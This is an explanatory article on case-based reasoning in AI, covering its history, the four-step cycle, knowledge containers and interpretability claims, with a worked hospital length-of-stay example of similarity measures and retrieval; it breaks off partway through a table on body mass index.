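# Case-based reasoning as an interpretable alternative to black-box prediction, and how experts build their knowledge into it

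## What case-based reasoning is and why it is called interpretable

Case-based reasoning is a method in artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. People reason this way too. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient and remembers another treated two weeks before. If the physician remembered the earlier patient because of similar important symptoms, and not because of hair colour, the physician can use that patient's diagnosis and treatment to decide what to do now.

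In a computer system, the remembered patient becomes a *case*, a stored record of a past problem and its solution or outcome. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) divides a case into three parts: a description of the problem, the solution applied, and the outcome. For a patient, these might be the symptoms and test results, the treatment, and whether the patient recovered. The *case base* is the collection of cases the system can use, and the *query* is the new problem, here the patient now in the consulting room. When the task is prediction, the "solution" may be just a label, such as the name of a disease.

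*CBR in Context* (Leake, 1996) states two assumptions about the world that the method depends on: similar problems have similar solutions, and the kinds of problem a reasoner meets tend to recur. Neither is guaranteed. If a small difference between two patients changes which treatment is right, a close match is a poor guide, and if every patient is unlike those before, past cases don't help with new ones.

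### The four-step cycle

Aamodt and Plaza divide the work into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. To *retrieve*, the system compares the query with the stored cases, usually by a numerical score, and picks the most similar one or several. To *reuse*, it applies the old solution to the new problem, sometimes by copying it unchanged. Bergmann, Althoff and colleagues (2009), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, recommend copying mostly for classification with few possible answers and many cases, since the case base then already contains every answer the system could need. Plans and product configurations have far more possible solutions than stored cases, so the system needs *adaptation*, which means changing a retrieved solution to allow for differences between the old case and the query. For example, a treatment plan that worked for one patient might need a change for another who has an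 additional illness.

In the next step, *revise*, someone tries the proposed solution in the real world or an expert reviews it, and they correct it if it fails. In the *retain* step, the system stores the new problem with its confirmed solution, so that one patient's case can serve as a precedent for later patients. Failures are also worth storing as warnings.

Few systems run the whole cycle on their own. Leake observed in 1996 that many developers had dropped adaptation because it was difficult, and built systems that retrieve a case, propose its solution and leave the rest to the user. In 2009, Bergmann and colleagues found that most practical applications still avoided extensive adaptation because the knowledge it requires is difficult and slow to collect.

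The cycle also includes an unusual kind of learning, in which the system stores its examples and puts off most of the generalising until a query arrives. *Case-based reasoning foundations* (Richter and Aamodt, 2006) calls this "lazy" learning. Most learning programs instead generalise in advance, for example into a set of rules or the numerical settings of a neural network. Because a case-based system keeps its old cases, a person can look them up, and the argument for interpretability depends on this.

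### Where the knowledge sits

Besides collecting cases, the people who build a case-based system have to decide what a case records, what makes two cases alike, and how to alter a solution that does not quite fit. The computer scientist Michael Richter proposed that such a system holds its knowledge in four places, now known as *knowledge containers*: the vocabulary, the case base, the similarity measure and the adaptation knowledge.

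Bergmann and Schaaf's *Structural Case-Based Reasoning and Ontology-Based Knowledge Management* illustrates the scheme with a help desk for computer hardware. The vocabulary holds the terms staff can use to describe a fault, such as the device's type, manufacturer, and read speed. The case base holds past faults, each linked to a document on possible remedies. The similarity measure records, for example, that a rewritable CD drive is more like a CD-ROM drive than a hard disk, or that the manufacturer matters more than the price in diagnosing a failure. Adaptation knowledge would consist of rules for altering an old remedy to suit a new device, but this help desk doesn't need any because it only gives the user a document.

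The designer decides how much knowledge goes into each container. Richter illustrated this with three extremes in a 1995 talk, *The Knowledge Contained in Similarity Measures*. If the case base contained every possible case, the system would only need to look up the answer. If the similarity measure gave 1 to any two cases of the same class and 0 to all others, it would already contain all the knowledge needed to classify a case, and one stored case per class would be enough. If the adaptation procedure could solve any problem from any starting point, it would hardly matter which case was retrieved. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and two systems with identical case bases can differ greatly in where their knowledge is.

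Richter advised building as little knowledge as possible into the system in advance, and as much as absolutely necessary, to make it easier to maintain. Adding a case is easy, and according to Richter and Aamodt, a person can enter one without understanding it. The vocabulary, the similarity measure and the adaptation rules are harder to change, and writing them by hand takes someone who knows the domain, so most of an expert's contribution goes into them. According to Pradeep and colleagues, few projects can fully develop all four knowledge containers, so a strong one often has to make up for a weak one.

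### From remindings to PROTOS and CASEY

Case-based reasoning came out of research on human memory. Roger Schank, who led an artificial intelligence group at Yale, argued that people understand new situations largely by being reminded of old ones, and that memory reorganises itself as experience accumulates. His student Janet Kolodner turned this into a program, CYRUS, which she described in her thesis, *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory* (Kolodner, 1980). CYRUS stored episodes from the lives of two American Secretaries of State, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie, and answered questions about them in English, such as when Vance last saw an oil field in the Middle East. It filed each new event under a general type and indexed it by what set it apart from other events of that type. Aamodt and Plaza regard CYRUS as the first system that might be called a case-based reasoner,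 although it recalled past events without making predictions from them.

Two programs of the late 1980s combined their cases with general knowledge of a domain. One of them, PROTOS, learned to diagnose hearing disorders from a human expert. *Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases* (Bareiss, Porter and Murray, 1989) reproduces an early session. Given a patient with a history of noise exposure and a notch at 4k in the hearing test, PROTOS suggests that the ear is normal and compares the patient with a known normal case, but three features don't match. The expert rejects the diagnosis, gives the right one (damage to the inner ear from noise) and explains that such damage usually causes the notch. PROTOS then stores the patient as its first example of the disorder and keeps the explanation to help judge later matches. Porter, Bareiss and Holte argue in *Concept Learning and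 Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains* that examples suit fields like this, where theory is too weak for programs that depend on abstract generalisations.

CASEY diagnosed heart patients, a domain with stronger theory, and could use an existing program that had a causal model of the cardiovascular system. Koton (1988), in *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning*, gives the example of a new patient, Oprah, for whom CASEY retrieves the case of an earlier patient, Mary. Mary's record includes a causal explanation of her symptoms. Part of that explanation is a thickened left ventricle, supported by a strain pattern on her electrocardiogram. Oprah has no such pattern, so CASEY searches the causal model for other signs of the same condition. It finds that Oprah has two of them, keeps the diagnosis, and replaces the strain pattern in the explanation with these two signs. If CASEY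 had been unable to resolve even one difference between the patients, it would have rejected the match. If no stored case had been suitable, the older program would have worked out the answer from scratch. In *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations* (1988), Koton reports that CASEY produced the same solutions as the causal model with about a hundredth of the effort. However, CASEY's check of a match is limited by the quality of the causal model, which could not represent two conditions jointly causing a third.

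### A narrow sense and a wide one

Aamodt and Plaza had rich systems such as PROTOS and CASEY in mind when they separated case-based reasoning proper from *instance-based* classification. In their view, a typical case contains a good deal of information and has some internal structure, so a bare list of attribute values with a class label does not qualify. A typical case-based system can also adapt what it retrieves, and it draws on general background knowledge. An instance-based classifier does neither. It makes up for the missing knowledge with more examples and returns the class of the nearest one.

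Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991), in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, describe IB1, the simplest version of instance-based learning. It stores every training example, puts all attributes on the same scale, weights them equally, and gives a new example the class of its most similar neighbour. Aha and colleagues accept that case-based systems differ in that they also modify cases and use parts of them, but present their own approach as a focused form of case-based learning. The distinction can be unclear in practice. One of their examples is ALFA, an assistant that a New York power company used to forecast electricity demand. It made a first estimate from similar past instances and then corrected it with rules, which looks very much like adapting a case. ALFA was as accurate as human experts and took two minutes, compared with their two hours.

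Recent work on interpretability mostly uses "case-based reasoning" in the wide sense. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes both nearest-neighbour classifiers and models that compare an input with prototypes, which are examples, or parts of examples, that the model has selected or learned as typical. Many of these would not count as typical case-based reasoning by the 1994 standard, so a result about nearest neighbours may not apply to a system like CASEY, or the other way round.

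### What the claim of interpretability amounts to

A *black-box model* turns inputs into predictions in a way people cannot follow. Its formula may be too complicated to understand, as in a large neural network, or its owner may keep the formula secret. Rudin and colleagues' standard example of a secret formula is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

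One response to such a model is to replace it with a model that is *interpretable by design*, meaning that people can read its computation directly, without a second model to explain it. A short decision tree is an example. Another is to keep the black box and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the prediction that a separate method produces afterwards, often by fitting a simpler model to the black box's inputs and outputs.

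A separate account of a model can be wrong about that model. For example, journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that race was important to COMPAS too. Rudin and colleagues consider that inference faulty, because an approximation can reach similar scores using different variables. Their criticism does not show that COMPAS ignores race, and its actual dependence on race remains unclear to outsiders.

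Advocates of case-based reasoning consider it interpretable by design because, in their view, the retrieved cases produce the prediction, so showing them to the user reveals its actual basis. Leake argued early on that a neural network could not explain its decisions and that a rule-based system had to cite rules its users might not understand or accept, whereas a case-based system could show the actual prior cases behind its result.

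The causal link between an old case and the prediction matters here, and showing the case on the screen does not establish that link. Pradeep and colleagues describe influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's prediction would change if one training example were removed or given more weight. A physician might see the same earlier patient on the screen with either method, but the case-based system used that patient's record to make its prediction, while influence functions picked out the record afterwards by estimating that it had mattered.

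Advocates also argue, more loosely, that case-based reasoning is easy to follow because people reason from cases themselves. Rudin and colleagues compare it to an ornithologist who identifies a bird by matching its features against known species. This resemblance may well make the output feel familiar, but the reasoning can still contain steps that nobody can check.

The precise claim also doesn't imply that the prediction is right. Koton complained that a case-based system without a causal model transfers the solution of the best match and "hopes for the best". Such a system may accurately report a bad basis for its prediction. Rudin and colleagues would count this in favour of interpretability, since they hold that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and sometimes they shouldn't.

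### Cases, similarity measure and adaptation

How interpretable a case-based reasoning system is depends on whether the user wants to inspect the cases, the similarity measure or the adaptation step. A system can let the user inspect one of these but not another.

The cases are usually the easiest part of a case-based system to understand. A physician can read an earlier patient's record and judge whether it looks relevant. But Rudin and colleagues warn that a query's nearest neighbours may represent their class poorly, in which case reading them explains little.

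The similarity measure determines why the system chose this earlier patient over all the others. If it compares a handful of attributes with stated weights, a person can follow the arithmetic. Richter's extreme measure, by contrast, gives 1 to cases of the same class and 0 to the rest. The retrieved case would be real but would explain nothing, because computing the similarity already requires deciding the new case's class. Something close to this can happen in current systems that look for nearest neighbours in a space a deep neural network has learned. The neighbours determine the prediction, but they are neighbours because of how the network transforms the input, which a person may be unable to follow. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models from those whose calculations people can follow only in part, and such a system seems to belong with the latter.

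Adaptation can make the retrieved case a misleading explanation. CASEY removed one piece of evidence, added two, and justified the changes with a causal model, so a user could see how the old solution became the new one. But if an opaque procedure rewrites most of the old solution, the retrieved case is only a starting point, and a user who takes it as the reason for the answer is misled. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this problem because it copies the old label unchanged. In that one respect, the simple systems that Aamodt and Plaza distinguish from case-based reasoning proper have a stronger claim to being interpretable.

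## How similar cases are found and turned into a prediction

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay after an operation. The patient is 78, has medium frailty and is coming in for planned surgery. The case base in this invented example holds five earlier patients:

| Case | Age | Frailty | Surgery | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | high | planned | 11 |
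| B | 62 | medium | planned | 5 |
| C | 80 | medium | emergency | 9 |
| D | 60 | high | emergency | 14 |
| E | 76 | high | emergency | 16 |

None of the five cases matches the query on every feature. A was nearly the same age and also had planned surgery, but was frailer. B had the same frailty and the same kind of surgery, but was 16 years younger. C was close in age and equally frail, but came in as an emergency. To rank them, the system needs a way to weigh these differences against each other.

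Most systems measure the similarity between a query and an old case in two steps. They first compare the two one attribute at a time, which gives a *local similarity* for each attribute. They then combine these scores into one *global similarity* for the whole case. Hoffmann, in a 2025 dissertation on learning similarity measures, calls this the local-global principle and credits it to Richter. Both kinds of score usually run from 0 to 1.

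### Comparing one attribute at a time

For a number, the designer usually lets similarity fall as the difference grows. The hospital uses a straight line:

age similarity = 1 − (difference in years) / 40

A two-year difference gives 0.95, a 16-year difference gives 0.6, and any difference of 40 years or more gives 0. Stahl's dissertation on similarity measures, which sets out many of the standard formulas, lists several other shapes. A threshold function gives 1 up to a certain difference and 0 beyond it. An exponential curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, while a sigmoid stays near 1, drops around a chosen point and levels off near 0. The system can also compare the logarithms of the values, so that the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 10 to 20.

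The score doesn't have to fall equally in both directions. Stahl's example is a shop that recommends products to a customer who has named a price limit. A product somewhat below the limit still scores 1, since customers like to pay less. If it is much cheaper, the score drops a little because some customers will suspect poor quality. Above the limit, the score stays fairly high as long as most customers would tolerate the extra cost, then drops noticeably.

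Categories can't be subtracted like numbers, so the designer writes their similarity scores into a table. In the hospital example, frailty scores 1 if the two patients have the same level and 0.5 if one is medium and the other high. Surgery scores 1 if it is the same for both and 0.2 otherwise. These tables can be lopsided too. In Stahl's table for computer casings, giving a mini-tower to a customer who asked for the larger midi-tower scores 0.7, but the reverse scores 0.9, on the assumption that people tolerate a bigger casing because it has more room for extension cards. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of categories, so twenty categories need 400 entries.

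A taxonomy, a tree of categories, saves much of this work. Bergmann's *On the Use of Taxonomies for Representing Case Features* uses a tree that divides graphics cards by type of chip and then into narrower groups. The designer gives each branching point one similarity value, and the values never decrease further down the tree. The similarity of two cards is the value at the lowest branching point above both. Two cards with the same make of chip meet low in the tree, so they score higher than two cards that share only the general category of graphics cards.

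### Combining the scores

The most common way to combine local similarities is a weighted sum. If s₁ to sₙ are the local similarities for n attributes, and w₁ to wₙ are the feature weights, which add up to 1, then

global similarity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose the hospital gives age a weight of 0.3, frailty 0.5 and surgery 0.2. Case A then scores 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.735. The table below gives the scores for all five cases under these weights and under a second set that makes age count most (0.6 for age, 0.2 each for frailty and surgery).

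| Case | Age similarity | Frailty similarity | Surgery similarity | Global, frailty counts most | Global, age counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.735 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.825 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.47 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.71 |

A weighted sum is easy to follow, but it can't express some relationships because it is calculated only from the local similarities, not the values behind them. If high frailty prolonged a stay mainly after emergency surgery, no choice of three fixed weights would capture that. Stahl's remedy is to add an attribute that records the combination.

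Many systems calculate a distance instead of a similarity. Dividing the distance by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from one converts it to a similarity. The way a system combines the differences in each attribute can change which case is nearest. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, give an example with three points, (1,1), (5,1) and (4,4). If the system simply adds the differences, (5,1) is 4 away from (1,1) and (4,4) is 6 away. If it cubes the differences, adds them and takes the cube root, (5,1) is still 4 away but (4,4) is only 3.78 away, so (4,4) is nearer. Higher powers give more weight to the attribute where two cases differ most.

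### From neighbours to a prediction

Once the cases have scores, the system can use either a fixed number of them (the *k* nearest) or every case above a minimum similarity. With *k* = 2 and the weights that favour frailty, the hospital retrieves B and C.

If the prediction is a class, the retrieved cases vote. In the simplest version, each case has one vote and the majority wins. In a weighted vote, closer cases count for more, and the class with the largest total weight wins. Suppose the hospital only wants to know whether the patient will stay longer than a week. B stayed 5 days and C stayed 9, so a simple vote is tied. If each vote is weighted by the case's similarity, "a week or less" wins by 0.88 to 0.825. Cunningham and Delany instead weight each vote by one divided by the distance, or by one divided by a power of the distance. This fails if an old case matches the query exactly, because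 the distance is then zero. They also describe an exponential weight that avoids this problem.

For a number such as days in hospital, the system takes an average. If S₁ to Sₖ are the global similarities of the retrieved cases and y₁ to yₖ are their outcomes, then

prediction = (S₁y₁ + S₂y₂ + … + Sₖyₖ) / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ)

For B and C, the weighted average is (0.88 × 5 + 0.825 × 9) / (0.88 + 0.825), or 6.9 days. Dividing by the sum of the similarities keeps the answer between the shortest and longest retrieved stays. No earlier patient stayed 6.9 days, so the method does more than copy an old outcome. Stahl regards a weighted vote as a simple form of adaptation.

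With the weights that favour age, the two nearest cases are A and C, and the same formula gives 10.0 days. This is three days more than before, although only the weights have changed and the patients, their records and the local similarities are the same. The change is also abrupt. If surgery keeps its weight of 0.2 and weight shifts from frailty to age, B drops out of the top two when the weight for age passes about 0.47, and the prediction jumps from 7.0 days at 0.47 to 10.0 at 0.48. Stahl warns that small deviations in the weights can lead to very different results, and describes setting them as "more an act of instinct than a well-founded decision process". Weights can come from experts or from data, but according to *LLsiM* (Lenz, Hoffmann and Bergmann, 2025), designers still typically define similarity measures by hand.

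This matters for the claim that the retrieved cases explain the prediction. A doctor who saw B and C would probably find them reasonable comparisons, and so would a doctor who saw A and C. Neither could tell from the patients' records that another plausible set of weights would have given a different prediction. To find that out, they would need to see the weights and the cases that narrowly missed selection.

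The choice of *k* also has a large effect. If the hospital used only the nearest case, the two sets of weights would give 5 and 11 days. With the nearest three, both sets retrieve A, B and C, and the predictions are 8.2 and 8.5 days. A larger *k* makes this prediction less sensitive to the weights, but it also brings in less similar patients and adds more records to read. With all five cases, the predictions rise to 10.2 and 10.7 days, largely because of D and E, the two frail emergency patients with the longest stays.

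### Similarity as an estimate of usefulness

Each old patient resembles the new one in some ways and not in others, so resemblance alone doesn't settle which set of weights is better. Bergmann and Schaaf say that case-based systems now treat similarity as an approximate measure of utility, meaning how useful an old case will be for the new problem, rather than as an arbitrary distance. Bergmann had argued this with other colleagues in 2001, and Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, summarise the view as similarity serving as a proxy for the usefulness of a solution.

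A case can resemble a new one without being useful for predicting its outcome. Two patients may share a birthday, a ward and a surgeon and still need to stay in hospital for very different lengths of time. Usefulness also depends on the purpose, so a similarity measure that works well for predicting length of stay may be poor at predicting infection. It can also depend on direction, as with the computer casings, where a larger casing is a better substitute for a smaller one than the other way round. According to Stahl and Gabel (2006), many systems use simple, general-purpose distance measures, although many domains need measures that include more specific knowledge.

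Nobody knows how useful an old case is until the new problem has been solved. Suppose the 78-year-old goes home after 10 days. The most useful cases then turn out to be A and C, which were each off by one day, while B, the most similar case under the weights that favour frailty, was off by five. Stahl proposes a test, run once the outcome is known, of whether the *m* most similar cases include the *n* most useful ones. With *n* = 2, the weights that favour age pass when *m* is 2, but those that favour frailty pass only if *m* is 3. One patient proves very little, but a developer can run the same test on many past queries and count how often each measure passes.

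Another objection is to relying on similarity at all when the system has to adapt what it retrieves. Smyth and Keane, whose work Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues review, point out that the most similar case may be impossible to adapt if the system lacks the right adaptation knowledge. They therefore had their system check during retrieval how easily it could adapt each case, which significantly reduced failures. One could see this check as a better estimate of usefulness rather than a rejection of similarity, since an old solution that cannot be adapted is of little use however similar the problem was.

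### Missing values and ties

Real records have gaps, and the system must still produce a score. Suppose B's file shows only that the patient's frailty was medium or high. Bergmann describes three ways to handle this. A pessimistic measure uses the worst possible match, an optimistic one uses the best, and a third averages over the possible values. With the weights that favour frailty, B's global similarity is 0.63 under the pessimistic measure, 0.88 under the optimistic one and 0.755 under the average. Under the pessimistic measure, B ranks below A and the hospital predicts 9.9 days. The optimistic measure gives 6.9 days and the average gives 7.1. The rule for missing information can therefore affect the prediction as much as the weights do, though a user may never see it.

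Bergmann also warns against confusing an unknown value with a deliberately general one. A customer who asks a shop for "an S3 graphics card" may be happy with any card that has an S3 chip, in which case every such card should score 1. A customer who asks a help desk about a fault in "an S3 graphics card" may not know the exact model, so a stored case about one S3 model might not apply and should score lower.

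When the query is missing information, the system can ask the user for it. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe a recommender by McSherry that stops asking questions once no further answer could lead to a more similar case.

If nobody can supply the missing value, ties become more likely. Suppose the new patient's frailty is medium or high, and nobody knows which. Under the pessimistic rule, every stored case gets 0.5 for frailty. C and E then tie for third place, because both are two years from the patient's age and both were emergencies. C stayed 9 days and E stayed 16. With *k* = 3, the prediction is 8.5 days if the system picks C and 10.5 if it picks E. Stahl's definition of a "best-n list" avoids this arbitrary choice by keeping every case that ties with the last one, which here gives four cases and a prediction of 10.2 days.

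Votes can also tie. *Local Distribution in Neighborhood for Classification* (2018) points out that weighting votes by distance doesn't break the tie if the neighbours from both classes are equally far away. The system then needs another rule, or it can report that the cases don't favour either class.

### A query far from every case

A system that always takes the *k* nearest cases will find *k* cases even if none is close. Suppose the hospital enters a 30-year-old with medium frailty who is having planned surgery. With the weights that favour frailty, the nearest cases are B and C, with similarities of 0.76 and 0.54. The system predicts 6.7 days from these two patients, who are aged 62 and 80. The prediction doesn't show how close the matches are, because the formula divides by the sum of the similarities, so halving both scores would give the same result.

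A minimum similarity helps, but the hospital has to set it carefully. A minimum of 0.8 would leave no cases and therefore no prediction, which seems right for this patient. A minimum of 0.7 would include B despite an age gap of 32 years, because B's perfect matches on frailty and surgery make up for the gap in the weighted sum. Showing the cases helps here because a doctor would notice at once that the system was comparing a 30-year-old with a 62-year-old.

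The vocabulary can also leave a query with no similar cases. Cunningham and Delany report an experiment on 1,000 e-mails, half of them spam, that compared two ways of choosing words to use as attributes. The odds ratio tended to choose rare words that strongly indicate one class, so 8.8% of the e-mails contained none of the chosen words and had no similarity to any stored case. With the other method, information gain, this happened to only 0.2%.

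### The cost of searching a large case base

The simplest search compares the query with every stored case. Search time grows in proportion to the number of cases and, for simple similarity measures, to the number of attributes. The search is fast for five patients but can be too slow for a large case base with a complicated similarity measure.

An index lets the system skip most comparisons. To build one kind of index, a *k-d tree*, the system splits the cases in two at the middle value of one attribute, then splits each half on another attribute, and continues until only small groups remain. For each query, it follows the branches to the matching group and finds the nearest case there. It then searches any other group that could contain a closer case and skips the rest. *Using k-d Trees to Improve the Retrieval Step in Case-Based Reasoning* (Wess et al., 1993) reports that the average effort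 grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so doubling the case base adds only about one more step.

The speed advantage disappears when cases have many attributes, and Cunningham and Delany put the limit at roughly 20. In their tests, k-d trees were fastest on three datasets with 8, 9 and 16 attributes, but on a credit dataset with 23 attributes they were slower than comparing the new case with every stored case. Many attributes can also hurt accuracy, because irrelevant ones may influence retrieval as much as useful ones.

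A *ball tree* groups cases by distance and can work better when cases have many attributes. However, it only works if the distance between two cases is the same in both directions and never longer than a detour through a third case. Stahl's table for computer casings is lopsided, so it doesn't meet the first condition, and a designer who builds in that kind of knowledge may not be able to use a ball tree to speed up the search.

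If the system doesn't need the very nearest cases, it can save much more time. Cunningham and Delany tested Annoy, a program that searches trees built partly at random and doesn't go back to check neighbouring branches. It was far faster than a full search and lost almost no accuracy on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which consists of letters, it needed more trees to match the full search's accuracy, but was still four times as fast. With an approximate search, the system still bases its prediction on the cases it shows, but they may not be the most similar ones it has.

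Another option is to store or search fewer cases. Smyth and McKenna's method, which Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe, first searches a small set of cases chosen to cover the same problems as the whole case base. It then searches only the cases related to the best match. In *Randomized Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Shafaei, Shahabi Sani and Lan (2026) add randomness to an existing method for compressing the stored examples. This often cuts the method's running time to between 0.1% and 1% of the original, with similar accuracy. A third option is to use faster hardware, which leaves the case base unchanged. An early system spread its comparisons over a massively parallel computer to work out how to pronounce English words, and *Improving Similarity-Based Retrieval Efficiency by Using Graphic Processing Units in Case-Based Reasoning* presents a way to run comparisons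 on graphics processors.

Search is hardest when a case is more than a list of attributes. A manufacturing process or a recipe, for example, may be stored as a graph, with steps and materials as points and their connections as lines. To compare two graphs, the system has to match the parts of one to the parts of the other, and Hoffmann notes that the time this takes can grow exponentially with their size. Mueller and Bergmann (2014) found the existing index methods unusable for such cases. Systems therefore often search in two stages, first picking out candidates with a quick, rough measure and then ranking them with a slower, more careful one. The second stage can't recover a useful case that the first one missed, so the gain in speed lowers quality somewhat. Hotz, Malburg and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Retrieval of Semantic Workflows in Process-Oriented Case-Based Reasoning*, turned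 the graphs into pictures and used an image-recognition model for the rough comparison. This made retrieval substantially faster, though its quality was generally somewhat below that of established methods.

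## How experts decide what a case records

A similarity measure can only compare what the cases contain. In the hospital example, someone decided that a case should record age, frailty, type of surgery and days in hospital, and that frailty should have a few fixed levels instead of a written description. These decisions make up the vocabulary.

The designer and the experts must first decide how much of each experience to keep. Cases very often contain only a problem and a solution, according to *Representation in case-based reasoning* (Bergmann, Kolodner and Plaza, 2006). Kolodner had proposed a fuller record with five parts: the situation and the goal, the solution (sometimes with the steps that led to it), the result, an explanation of the result, and any lessons. If a case has only the first two parts, a doctor can see that an earlier patient received a certain drug but not whether it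 helped.

### Choosing fields, values and units

Experts often find it easier to tell the story of a case than to list its attributes. A surgeon might say that a patient "was managing well at home". The surgeon and the designer could turn that into a field called "help needed with daily tasks in the week before admission", with the values none, some and full. They would also have to agree on units and ranges for numbers, since a weight of 150 could be in pounds or kilograms and an age of 780 must be a typing error. They would need to merge synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" into one value. *Challenges and Support Potentials in the Development of Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (Grewenig, Zeyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey of the field in which the difficulty developers named most often in working with experts was finding a common vocabulary.

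The level of detail is a compromise. If the diagnosis field has a separate value for every kind of fracture, few patients will share a value. If the only value is "fracture", a broken hip and a broken wrist look the same. A taxonomy, like the tree of graphics cards in the previous section, lets the designer keep both levels.

A taxonomy also lets an expert enter general knowledge as a single case. In Bergmann's example, an expert knows of a fault that can occur with any graphics card that has an S3 chip. Entering the fault once, under "S3 graphics card", has the same effect as storing four cases, one for each such card in the tree. Bergmann recommends taxonomies when the designer can define non-overlapping groups in advance. Pneumonia, which is both an infection and a lung disease, would be awkward to place in such a tree.

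### Two tests of a vocabulary

Bergmann and Schaaf give two tests. The first, which they call utility distinguishability, is whether the recorded attributes are enough to decide if an old case is useful in a new situation. If two cases need different solutions but have the same description, the designer has to add an attribute or a class. For example, a help desk that records only "printer does not print" can't tell an empty cartridge from a broken cable.

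The second test is common understanding, which means that everyone who enters cases or queries should describe the same thing in the same way. Suppose another nurse had rated patient A's frailty as medium instead of high. With the weights that favour frailty, A's similarity to the 78-year-old would rise from 0.735 to 0.985. A would move from third place to first, and the prediction from the two nearest cases would change from 6.9 days to 8.2, although A has not changed. A hospital can check for this by having two people describe the same patients independently and counting how often they disagree.

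According to Bergmann and Schaaf, designers also usually try to avoid attributes that repeat or determine one another, because this makes the similarity measure easier to design. They treat this as a guideline, not a requirement.

### Lists, objects, graphs and free text

The simplest case record is a flat list of attributes and values, like a row in the hospital's table. An expert can fill it in quickly and a user can read it at a glance. It suits problems in which every case has the same fields. A program can still compare flat lists in complex ways. PROTOS, the program for hearing disorders, stored its cases as flat lists but used the expert's explanations to connect features that didn't match exactly.

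An *object-oriented* case consists of linked records for the parts of a thing. In Bergmann and Schaaf's help desk, the record for a PC links to separate records for its main board and hard disk. Each part belongs to a class, and narrower classes inherit the attributes of broader ones. The CD writer class, for example, inherits a manufacturer from storage devices and a read speed from optical storage devices, and adds a write speed. An expert can therefore record what kind of thing each part is and how the parts fit together. To compare a CD-ROM drive with a hard disk, the system compares only the attributes they share and also uses a score for how similar the two classes are.

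If the order of events matters, the expert may need to record the case as a graph. In *Large Language Models as Knowledge Engineers*, Brand, Malburg and Bergmann describe cases that control a small model factory. In one, a machine moves a metal sheet, another drills eight holes in it, and then the sheet moves on. The graph's links show the order of the steps and the state of the sheet before and after each one. A list of attributes could record the drilling and transport, but it would need extra fields to show their order.

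A case can record repeated measurements as a time series, which shows how they change. A doctor can see whether a fever is rising or falling from temperatures taken every four hours, but not from a single reading of 38.5°C. The designer then has to decide how to line up series that differ in length or start at different stages of an illness.

Free text takes the least preparation, because organisations already have bug reports, case notes and lists of frequently asked questions. It can preserve details that nobody thought to create a field for, but the system has to recognise when two differently worded passages mean the same thing. Some systems combine the forms. Bergmann and colleagues mention an aircraft design system whose cases contain a map of the components and text explaining the design decisions.

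### Getting fields out of text

Turning text into fields used to take a great deal of expert work. Lenz's *Knowledge Sources for Textual CBR Applications* describes customer-support systems from the 1990s that used up to seven layers of knowledge. The lower layers recognised ordinary keywords and their synonyms, and could be reused for other subjects in the same language. The other layers needed experts, who helped identify product names and technical phrases, explained how technical terms related to each other, and decided which attributes and values mattered.

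Lenz used a system for Siemens's automation equipment to test whether this work was worthwhile. Only specialists could judge which documents were relevant to a question, and they had little time for an academic study. Lenz therefore reworded questions from the existing document collection, where the right answers were already known, and checked whether the system still found them. Its results got worse as Lenz removed layers, though only slightly when he removed the top one, which extracted attribute values from running text. The rewordings kept the names of devices and components, which probably made the layers that recognised those names look more useful than they would be for real customers' questions.

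Later tools automated more of the work. *Extracting knowledge from web communities and linked data for case-based reasoning systems* (Sauer and Roth-Berghofer, 2014) describes a tool that collected terms from a German forum on travel medicine and arranged them in taxonomies. By manual count, the first 100 posts contained 38 names of medicines. The tool identified 22 of these and wrongly labelled four other terms as medicines. A person still had to check the taxonomies.

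Language models can now do much of the extraction without a hand-built dictionary. Brand and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 to draft both vocabulary and cases for the factory, and got better results when the prompt included instructions and plain language. In *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), a model turns a doctor's notes into a set of symptoms, a list of medicines, the patient's background and the doctor's first hypothesis. The model is instructed to fill in only what the notes explicitly support. A plausible guess, once in a field, would look exactly like a recorded fact. Having many items to extract can also be a problem. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025), which used invented credit card applications, language models performed worse as the number of relevant features grew.

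Even when extraction works perfectly, someone has to decide which fields the model should fill. A model can suggest candidate fields from old records, but it can't recover facts that nobody wrote down.

### Completion rules and derived attributes

Sometimes the quantity an expert cares about isn't in the raw fields but can be calculated from them. A *completion rule* does this calculation and adds the result to the case as a *derived attribute*. *CBR-Works 4*, the manual for a case-based reasoning package, gives the example of a travel agency whose cases record the numbers of adults and children. A rule adds them to get the total number of travellers, which is what matters when booking an apartment. The system applies the rule to both the stored cases and the query so that it can compare them.

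Suppose a hospital wants to find patients of similar build, and records weight and height. The query is a patient who weighs 90 kg and is 1.90 m tall. The case base contains two earlier patients, F and G. A doctor adds a rule for body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

| Patient | Weight | Height | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
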